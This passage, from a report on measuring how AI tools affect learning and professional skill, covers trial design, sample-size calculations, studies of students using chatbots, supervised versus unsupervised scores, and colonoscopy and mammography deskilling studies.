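5. A separate experiment randomly assigns students to assistants that give answers, offer hints, give feedback on attempts or evaluate them.

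Two failed pilots shaped this plan. In one, Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by their opening verbs. Two people who read a sample of 100 in full had an agreement score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between people and the verb method was only 0.49, so the plan has people check the labels. In the other pilot, Fan looked at 181 university students whose conversations and grades were already public. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they had AI, than on supervised exams. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the difference to AI.

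The fourth step tests whether the patterns that look risky in trials go with lower scores in everyday use. Fan acknowledges that it cannot prove that a way of using AI causes or prevents learning. Fan would count it as evidence of harm if students who delegated more did worse later, the pattern appeared at several sites and remained after adjusting for who chose to delegate, and the experiment found an effect in the same direction. It would be evidence of benefit if students did equally well or better, and also saved time, when they kept the thinking for themselves.

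A school could easily turn such a study into surveillance, since data that link conversations to test scores would also help it catch students who cheat. Fan would let students opt out without academic penalty and put researchers, rather than the people who grade or discipline students, in charge of the data. The researchers would keep the data for a limited time, let others audit the labels, and never use them for high-stakes decisions about an individual. They would also check whether the program misreads multilingual students and students with disabilities more often than others. Fan thinks students and teachers should help design the study, but admits drafting the proposal without them.

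Asking for consent protects students but can distort the results, because the students who delegate the most work to AI may be the most likely to refuse. In Li and colleagues' trial, an average of 79% of students consented, but in a quarter of classes 60% or fewer did. The researchers also collected anonymous averages for whole classes, including the students who refused, and the results were similar. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

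The closest attempt at Fan's study is under way in Estonia. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes measures that the company developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford and is testing with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. Programs search de-identified conversations for "learning moments" and follow each learner over several months. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and schools can add exam scores. Apolitical reports that the research includes a randomised trial, but according to the Korean summary, OpenAI's November report still contained no learning results.

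Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure for its own product. That suspicion doesn't show that the measure is wrong, but several of its components score how students behave while using ChatGPT, and students can look persistent and engaged there without being able to do the work alone. Exams that the company neither writes nor marks would be more convincing. OpenAI itself recommends that governments commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

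### Choose a comparison

Schools change for many reasons, so a fall in scores after AI arrives may have another cause. A baseline from before deployment helps, especially when the evaluator also has one for a comparison group. The evaluator can then subtract the comparison group's change from the AI group's change, as in the formula for a tool's effect on competence. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is more believable when their scores moved together for several years beforehand.

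The choice of baseline years can determine the estimated effect of AI. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses by how much of their work AI could do. Grades in courses where AI could do more of the work fell relative to the others early in the COVID-19 pandemic, then recovered before generative AI arrived. Anyone who used 2020 as the baseline would have attributed the recovery to AI. Li and colleagues excluded data from lockdowns and required each baseline to come from the same course and instructor.

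Comparison groups that don't use AI are also now hard to find. Before Estonia's programme began, between 64% and 90% of its students were already using commercial tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical. Li and colleagues accepted only projects that went beyond what students could already do with ordinary chatbots. Their trial therefore measures what a teacher's own AI design adds, not the effect of AI on universities.

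### Randomise classes or schools

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure. Assigning individuals is the most efficient method, and it works when one person's use doesn't affect anyone else. In a classroom it often does:

- **Teachers** plan one lesson for everybody. If half the class has an AI tutor and the teacher drops basic exercises as a result, the other half loses them too.
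- **Standards** apply to everybody. A teacher who sees better essays may mark more strictly or set harder ones. Students with and without AI face the same change, so comparing them won't reveal it.
- **Peers** share answers, explanations and habits. A student without the tool may learn from a friend who has it, or stop trying when everyone else finishes in five minutes.

A comparison between individuals misses some or all of these shared effects, though researchers can sometimes check for them. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), a study of researchers who publish together, removed anyone linked to a co-author who used AI from the comparison group. AI users still published more, but the check doesn't measure how much they had influenced their colleagues.

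Individual assignment can also upset people. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment at Corvinus University of Budapest that allowed a random half of an operations research class to use AI in lessons and exams. The organisers promised whichever group did worse enough extra points to equalise the averages, but many students still saw the experiment as a major disruption. The promise may also have affected the results, since it weakened the reward for doing better.

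Cluster-randomised trials avoid much of this by giving everyone in a class or school the same treatment. Moratti reports in *How to choose the right level of randomisation in trials* that most of the Education Endowment Foundation's more than 200 trials work this way. Moratti advises evaluators to consider how easily the control group could pick up the programme, and notes that a whole-school programme can only be tested on whole schools. In AI trials, each randomised group should be large enough to contain the effect being studied. Randomising classes is enough to study help between classmates, but studying a change in how a department marks essays requires randomising departments or schools.

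Li and colleagues randomised classes, usually putting everyone who taught the same course at the same university in the same group. But a professor who entered two classes had one in each group, and could have carried ideas between them. Instructors in both groups also received training in AI design. The trial therefore isolates the effect of using the tools in class, because any benefit professors got from the training would appear in both groups.

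### When nobody can be refused the tool

An institution that plans to give everyone a tool can still measure its effect by choosing at random who gets it first. In this design, called a *staggered rollout*, those still waiting serve as the comparison. Li and colleagues made their control classes wait one teaching term. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a planned trial in which some college departments will receive guidance on Microsoft's AI assistant in February 2027 and the others in June. Teachers will record their planning time in weekly diaries, and colleges will receive £100 if teachers don't share the guidance during the trial.

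Estonia gave its programme to all 154 upper secondary schools in the first year so that every student had the same access. That was fair, but it ruled out comparing schools that started early with schools that started late. How long the control group waits before getting AI also matters. Every instructor in Li and colleagues' control group adopted AI the next time they taught, so there was no comparison group left for measuring harms that take longer to appear.

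If people can already use the tool, evaluators can randomise encouragement, such as a reminder or a free lesson. The effect on those whom it persuades is:

effect of use = difference in scores ÷ difference in use

Suppose reminders raise the share of students who use a tutor from 40% to 60%, and raise the average score by 0.04 standard deviations. Dividing 0.04 by 0.20 gives an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for the students who used the tutor because of the reminder. The effect may be different for students who would have used it anyway. The calculation fails if the reminder improves scores in some other way, for instance by prompting students to revise. An evaluator can send reminders to whole classes to capture effects between classmates.

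### Work out how many classes the trial needs

A trial that is too small will often miss a real effect, and its organisers may then conclude that AI did no harm. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, set out the standard calculation. For a trial that randomises individuals, it is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

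Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. For an effect of 0.2, the study needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group.

Students in the same class resemble one another, partly because they share a teacher, so each extra student from that class adds less information. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of all the variation in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. With *n* students in each class, the evaluator multiplies the sample by:

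1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, randomising whole classes multiplies the required sample by 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. The trial then needs about 1,800 students per group, or 73 classes. The total is 146 classes and 3,650 students, compared with 784 students if the evaluator could randomise individuals.

Larger classes would hardly reduce the number of classes needed. With 50 students in each, the trial would still need 66 classes per group, and no class size could bring the number below 59. The intraclass correlation matters much more, since a value of 0.05 would require 35 classes per group and a value of 0.25 would require 110. Evaluators can estimate it from earlier data. Sheffield Hallam University's *Study investigating parameters commonly used for statistical power and sample size calculations* provides values for English schools, and *Intraclass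 Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education* compiles others. Rutterford and colleagues warn that these estimates are often very uncertain, and that unequal class sizes increase the number of classes needed. If the trial randomises schools, students are grouped by class within each school, and *Does the classroom level matter* finds that ignoring this grouping can badly weaken a trial.

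Testing students beforehand is the cheapest way to shrink the trial. If earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, for both individual students and class averages, they account for about half of the variation in later scores (0.7² = 0.49). Adjusting for them cuts the number of classes needed per group from 73 to about 37. The test also provides the baseline, so there is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

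Halving the effect a trial must detect quadruples the sample it needs. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, since everyday use is messier than a trial. Detecting 0.1 would take 289 classes per group without a prior test. Weak encouragement also calls for a larger sample, because it shrinks the difference the trial has to detect. In the reminder example, that difference is 0.04 in average scores, which takes 25 times as many people to detect as a difference of 0.2.

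Li and colleagues' trial shows how demanding this is. Their analysis of learning used 44 sets of class results from the trial, with results from earlier terms for comparison. An effect had to be about 0.36 or more for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The analysis found a statistically significant effect of 0.32, but a trial of that size would probably have missed a true effect of 0.2 in either direction. Most evaluators of apprenticeships or hospital training will not be able to recruit even 44 workplaces, so they should collect several years of baseline data, delay the later groups in a staggered rollout for as long as they can, and publish the range of effects their results cannot rule out. If that range includes a loss large enough to matter, a finding of no significant effect is not a reason to think the tool is safe.

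## Test what students can do without the tool

Most trials that take AI away before testing people have used students. Those who had practised with AI did worse than the others in some trials and better in others. A school needs to know why, because a tool that raises marks all term could leave students either better or worse at working without it.

### Three trials that found losses and one that found gains

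*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 50 maths classes at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils, to one of three ways of practising. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and everyone then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. One group practised with the textbook and their notes. Another also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, which usually gave an answer when asked. The last group had a tutor built on the same model. The researchers gave it the correct solution and common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but never the full solution.

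Pupils who had only books scored 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. Those with the plain chatbot scored 14 points (48%) higher, and those with the tutor scored 36 points (127%) higher. On the exam, the book group averaged 32. The plain-chatbot group scored 5 points (17%) lower, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group. Given the margin of error, the tutor could have lowered exam scores by at most about 3 points. The exam came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show what pupils remembered a month later.

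*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for 10 to 15 minutes, some with GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, while the others solved 74%.

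That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%). In the third, on reading, the gap was 13 points.

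Liu and colleagues also counted how often people pressed a "skip" button. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping suggests someone had stopped trying. AI users skipped more in all three experiments, but in the second, the largest, the difference could have been chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that they do worse. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers either, and students may try harder in an exam that counts.

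A trial in Brazil tested students after a much longer delay. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui gave 120 business undergraduates two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in AI, half of them with ChatGPT running GPT-4. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the comparison group got 68.5%. Only 85 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. The questions covered every topic, although each student had presented only one. Barcaui gave no test straight after the presentations, so the result can't show whether the ChatGPT users had learned less or forgotten faster.

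Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI, which nearly always meant ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On a test taken afterward without AI, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later they still led by 5.1 points. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but the essays they wrote without it a week later were clearer and more relevant. Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that it accounts for at most about a third.

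| Learners and tool | Time before the test | Unaided score compared with no AI | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils, plain GPT-4 chatbot | None | 5 points lower | −0.19 |
| Turkish pupils, GPT-4 tutor that gave hints | None | No detectable change | About 0 |
| American adults, GPT-5 (second experiment) | None | 6 points lower | −0.20 |
| Brazilian undergraduates, GPT-4 | 45 days | 11 points lower | −0.68 |
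| American undergraduates, mostly GPT-4o | 1 week | 5 points higher | +0.27 |

### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that some tools give answers and others give hints, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the two kinds of tool at random. But the tutor that gave hints also had the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot got the answer right only 51% of the time. The trial therefore shows that the tutor as a whole was safer, but not that the hints were the reason.

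Their other data do suggest that the hints were responsible. Pupils with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer. When the chatbot's reasoning on a practice problem was wrong, their practice scores fell, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that they did worse on the matching exam problem. If pupils had learned the faulty reasoning, they would probably have repeated it in the exam, so they seem to have copied the answers without learning from them. If so, a more accurate chatbot would have raised their practice scores further without preventing the loss.

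Other trials only observed how students used AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. As at Middlebury, where the gains faded for students who had AI write for them, these people chose how to use it, so the difference in scores may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. In another of Liu and colleagues' results, people who had the assistant but said they did not use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. An unused assistant is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the test beforehand did not detect it.

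Tools can also withhold too much help. Fan reviews a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback for a semester. Those who got direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only questions to reflect on, and a mixture worked best. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions. In another trial in Fan's review, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 adults practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

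It also matters whether AI takes over the work that the test examines. The Turkish chatbot solved the kind of problem that pupils later faced in the exam. At Middlebury, AI took over some of the drafting, while the knowledge test covered facts and concepts. Students who had AI spent 12% less of their time writing and 10% more reading and searching, which may be why they knew more. No trial has randomised whether AI takes over the tested work, but this difference would explain how students can hand over part of a task and still learn more from the rest.

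Study time may explain even more. Students in the Middlebury laboratory had little else to do, and those with AI studied for as long as the others. In Brazil, students worked in their own time, and the ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the other group. When Barcaui adjusted for hours studied, the gap fell from 11 points to 6.5. The full 11-point gap still matters to a school, because stopping early is part of how students use AI. In discussing their own result, Contractor and Reyes also caution that students could learn more per hour with AI and still learn less overall.

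The effect could also depend on how strong the students already are. Middlebury's students had strong grades overall, but the quarter with the lowest grades gained only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the other quarters. Each quarter had only about 50 students, so this is a reason to look for a difference in other schools rather than proof of one.

The length of the delay alone can't explain the pattern, since tests taken immediately showed both losses and gains. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain it either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT, or between short and long periods of use.

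### When AI acts as a coach

Results look better for AI across the full set of trials than in the most quoted ones. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Students often did worse when AI could do the practice for them and better when it coached them. For example, a tutor based on the course textbook raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations. The average may be too high if researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results, and Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics teaching that found substantial signs of this.

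Some of the encouraging evidence comes from Nigeria, where teachers guided pupils in using Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English classes. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations from this trial and another of teacher-guided chatbot use. These results support using a chatbot with a teacher's guidance, but provide little evidence about giving pupils accounts without it. A school that wants to copy the Nigerian programme should compare it with an after-school class without AI, because the extra teaching might help by itself.

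AI can also write help that teachers check in advance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an early experiment with 274 people. Maths learners who received ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those who got no help. Results for hints written by human tutors were not detectably different from those for ChatGPT's. Learners could not ask a chatbot to finish the problem for them.

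Large AI companies now offer "learning modes" that are supposed to guide students instead of answering for them. Fan looked for studies of what students learn from these modes and had found none by mid-2026. The Turkish tutor's results may not carry over to them, because pupils used it on laptops that opened nothing else, with a teacher in the room. A student at home who gets a hint can switch the mode off or paste the question into another chatbot. Even Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by a company that sells AI to schools, warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when used without guidance.

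### The gap between supervised and unsupervised scores

Trials show how a tool affects the students who take part. A school also needs to know whether its marks still mean what they used to. It can get some indication by comparing work that students do alone at home with work they do under supervision.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ALEKS, the online maths program behind the diverging test scores that Fan cites. Using 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025, it compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

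Students who spend less time aren't necessarily learning less, since they might just have become more efficient. To check, the researchers looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. Students who took it unsupervised had sped up on word problems by about 12% relative to graph problems, while those who were supervised hadn't sped up at all. Greater efficiency can't easily explain that difference.

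The accuracy results come from far less data: 6,698 supervised answers and 3,223 unsupervised ones, all to questions that the program picked at random. Relative to graph problems, the odds of getting a word problem right (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If 70% of students would otherwise have answered a problem correctly, these changes imply that 64% would now do so under supervision and 81% without it. The true fall in the supervised odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

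Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can easily explain both changes. The rise in unsupervised scores is strong evidence that students used AI during the test, but the fall in supervised scores is weaker evidence that AI had reduced their learning. If students had become worse at reading, for instance, their supervised scores on word problems would also have fallen, and using AI would have hidden the decline on unsupervised tests. The researchers could not observe AI use directly, and the data on study time and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

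Another study comes closer to linking the two. As Contractor and Reyes report, Strömberg and colleagues found that AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks on it.

The gap can affect teaching as well as marks. ALEKS uses students' answers to select what they should study next, so a student who pastes in AI's answers may move on to material that depends on something they never learned. A teacher who plans lessons around homework marks could also move a whole class on too soon.

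### When teachers use AI to teach and mark

FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a trial by Sungu and colleagues with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. For ten weeks, about half the teachers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant built around the national curriculum. They used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons less interesting and enjoyable than other pupils did. Average scores on external exams didn't change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

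Sungu suspects that stronger teachers rewrote what the assistant produced while weaker ones used it as it was. The researchers didn't observe lessons or read the materials, so they can't confirm this. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of adding this particular assistant. A school with a different one might get a different result.

If AI both drafts and marks an essay, the school may get an accurate mark for the essay but learn nothing about the student. Human marking isn't a perfect standard, though. Fan cites research that predicted grades much better when it took account of the teacher's past marking as well as the student's answer, which suggests that marks partly reflect who gave them. Fan also reports that AI marking of open-ended tests can reach the usual standard of reliability with as few as 14 questions. A school could use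 AI marking to make frequent supervised tests practical, and ask teachers to keep reading a sample of the answers so that they still see how their students think.

Software that claims to detect AI-written text can't replace a supervised test. Contractor and Reyes ran one of the best detectors on essays written by students who were barred from using AI and watched by two proctors. The detector flagged 12.8% of the text as AI-written. A few of these students may have cheated, but a school that relied on such software would probably accuse some who had not.

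These uses of AI can hide inequality as well. In the first Turkish trial, both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice marks, but not of exam marks. A school that looked only at practice marks would have thought its weakest pupils were catching up. Fan also notes that tools designed to support learning tend to reach students who already have more support.

### How grades can rise while a credential loses meaning

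Many courses combine coursework with a supervised exam. Let *w* be the share of the final mark that comes from coursework, *c* the student's coursework mark and *p* the pass mark. The lowest exam score with which the student can pass is:

minimum exam score = (p − w × c) / (1 − w)

Suppose coursework counts for 60% of the final mark, an exam counts for the rest, and the pass mark is 50. Before AI, a student who got 50 for coursework also needed 50 in the exam. If AI now lifts the coursework mark to 85, coursework contributes 51 points to the final mark, and the student passes even with a zero in the exam. Cutting the weight of coursework to 30% helps, but the student can still pass with 35 in the exam.

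The school would see more students passing and higher average marks, and might credit better teaching. An employer or university that relies on the certificate would see new arrivals who can't do what earlier ones could. This can happen even if students learn as much as before, because more of the weaker students now pass.

Grade inflation may then make coursework marks an even weaker measure of what students can do. Contractor and Reyes point out that when grades are inflated, effort matters less for getting a good one, so students have more reason to let AI do their coursework and spend the time on something else.

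The simplest remedy is to require students to pass the supervised part separately. But a timed exam can't test everything, and Rismanchian and colleagues warn that supervising all assessment would burden the poorest institutions most. They would rather set more problems that AI does poorly on, such as those with interactive graphs, but accept that AI that can see images and operate a browser will keep reducing the number of such problems. Certificates could also show two marks, one for work done with AI and one for work done without it, since employers may well want to know both.

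### A test a school can run in one term

This plan suits a 12-week term and a course with several parallel classes. A single school will rarely have enough classes to detect a modest effect, so it should try to join with other schools that teach the same course.

1. Before term, choose one unit, the skill it teaches and the loss that would count as harm. Write two versions of a test, A and B, that are equally hard. Some questions should resemble the practice problems, and others should need the same idea in an unfamiliar setting.
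2. In week 1, give all students a short supervised test without AI. Pair classes with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which class in each pair gets the tool.
3. In weeks 2 to 7, teach both groups the same unit with the same homework. Set the tool up exactly as the school would use it afterwards. Record how long students study and how long teachers spend marking and talking to them about their work.
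4. In week 8, have half of each class do version A at home and version B under supervision, while the other half does the reverse. Everyone's supervised paper counts towards the main comparison between the groups.
5. In week 12, give a supervised test with new questions on the same unit. Don't teach the unit again in between or announce the test, so that students don't revise for it.
6. Ask people who don't know which classes had the tool to mark the papers. Compare the two groups' supervised scores, adjusting for week 1, and keep every student in the group to which the coin assigned them.

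The last rule matters because the students who use a tool most may be unusual. Bastani and colleagues followed it even when a few class sessions did not get the planned tool, for instance because the laptops arrived late.

The two versions in week 8 let the school measure how far unsupervised marks can be trusted:

supervision gap = average score at home − average score under supervision

Because each version is used in both places, a difference in difficulty between versions can't create the gap. Some gap is normal, since students at home can look things up and take longer, so the school should repeat the exercise every year to see whether the gap grows. It should also calculate the gap for each class, because an average could hide a few classes where homework marks no longer show much about what students can do without the tool.

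Staff need to collect phones and watch the room during supervised tests, because even students under observation at Middlebury broke the rules. Asking students about their AI use is not enough. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. Students also can't reliably judge what they have learned. In Turkey, pupils with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

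### Signs that something has gone wrong

Some of these signs point to a problem with the tool, others to a problem with the test.

| What the school sees | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks rise but supervised scores fall | The tool is doing the work that the unit should teach | Switch from answers to hints, and stop counting homework towards the final mark |
| Scores hold up in week 8 but fall behind by week 12 | Students learned enough for the first test but didn't retain it | Add practice without AI, spread over several weeks |
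| Only the weakest students lose ground | They can't use the hints, or ask for answers more often | Have a teacher guide them, and check their scores separately |
| Teachers save time but talk to students less | The tool has replaced feedback as well as paperwork | Set aside some of the saved time for feedback |
| Homework marks jump in the classes without the tool | Students are using other AI at home | Describe the result as the effect of this tool, not of AI |
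| Many more students miss the last test in one group | The remaining students no longer make a fair comparison | Compare the week 1 scores of those who stayed and those who left |
| Nearly everyone gets full marks, or nearly no marks | The test is too easy or too hard to reveal a difference | Rewrite it and treat this term as a trial run |

If the supervised scores in week 8 show a loss larger than the limit set before term, the school should withdraw the tool or change how it works. It should still give the week 12 test to find out whether students recover. Even if the tool doesn't raise scores, the school has a good reason to keep it if students do just as well without it in week 12 and teachers have gained an hour a week to spend with them.

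## Test working professionals without the tool

The most discussed attempt to test experienced workers before and after an AI tool arrives comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors already track a suitable measure, the *adenoma detection rate*, which is the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates go with better cancer prevention.

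### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Whether the AI was on depended on the date of the procedure, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

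In the three months before AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or 21% in relative terms. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

The margin of error for a difference between two shares, *p*₁ of *n*₁ procedures and *p*₂ of *n*₂, is:

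margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The margin of error here is 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, or 6% to 34% in relative terms. This calculation treats every procedure as independent, although the same 19 doctors did them all. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced.

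With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 procedures, or 25.3%. That was 3 points higher than on days without AI in the same period, but 3 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced. Either difference alone could be due to chance. A study that left out the earlier months would have found only the gain. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other days and had become worse without it.

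### What else could explain the fall

The study had no control group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Rushed doctors might miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. However, the extra procedures replaced screening ones, so the doctors may not have been any busier overall.

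The patients changed too. More were men (45%, up from 38%), which should have raised detection, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they couldn't fully check whether people from the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas.

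Detection also fell most in the centres where it had been highest, and unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less focused when it is off. Lapsed attention would harm patients as much as lost skill, but doctors might recover from it faster. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas were too rare, however, for us to be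 sure.

### Replications and replies

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was no different from their rate before it.

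The two studies conflict less than they seem to. By the same calculation as for the Polish data, the change among experienced Norwegian doctors could be anything from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

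*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but pointed out that developers of the software were on the research team. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reported that doctors found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Another possible explanation is that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, since patients were not assigned to rooms at random.

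Other doctors accept the Polish result but dispute what it means. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors may practise spotting growths less and put the effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. If so, the detection rate with the software on should have been higher than the rate before AI, but in Poland it wasn't. In reply to this letter and other critics, the Polish team called its work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

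### A service can improve while nobody measures its staff

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report much better results from breast screening. Their Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. False alarms were equally rare, and radiologists had less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

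These figures describe radiologists working with the software, and they could have been the same whether the radiologists' own skill had risen, stayed the same or fallen. A hospital that adopted the system would know that its patients were better off, but not how well its radiologists could work without it.

Radiologists' unaided skill matters even when the AI is working, because the 80.5% detection rate depends partly on radiologists correcting the software. If they lost the ability to do that, detection with AI would eventually fall too, and a hospital without unaided scores could not tell whether the staff or the software had got worse. Outages alone are a weak reason to worry about losing this skill. If the AI worked on 95% of days and the radiologists found no cancers on the others, the service would still find 0.95 × 80.5 = 76.5% of cancers, more than two radiologists found without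 AI. A screening appointment can also usually wait a few days.

### Developers learning a new library

Experienced people also have to learn new things, and AI may affect that learning differently than it affects the skills they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. All of them could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution.

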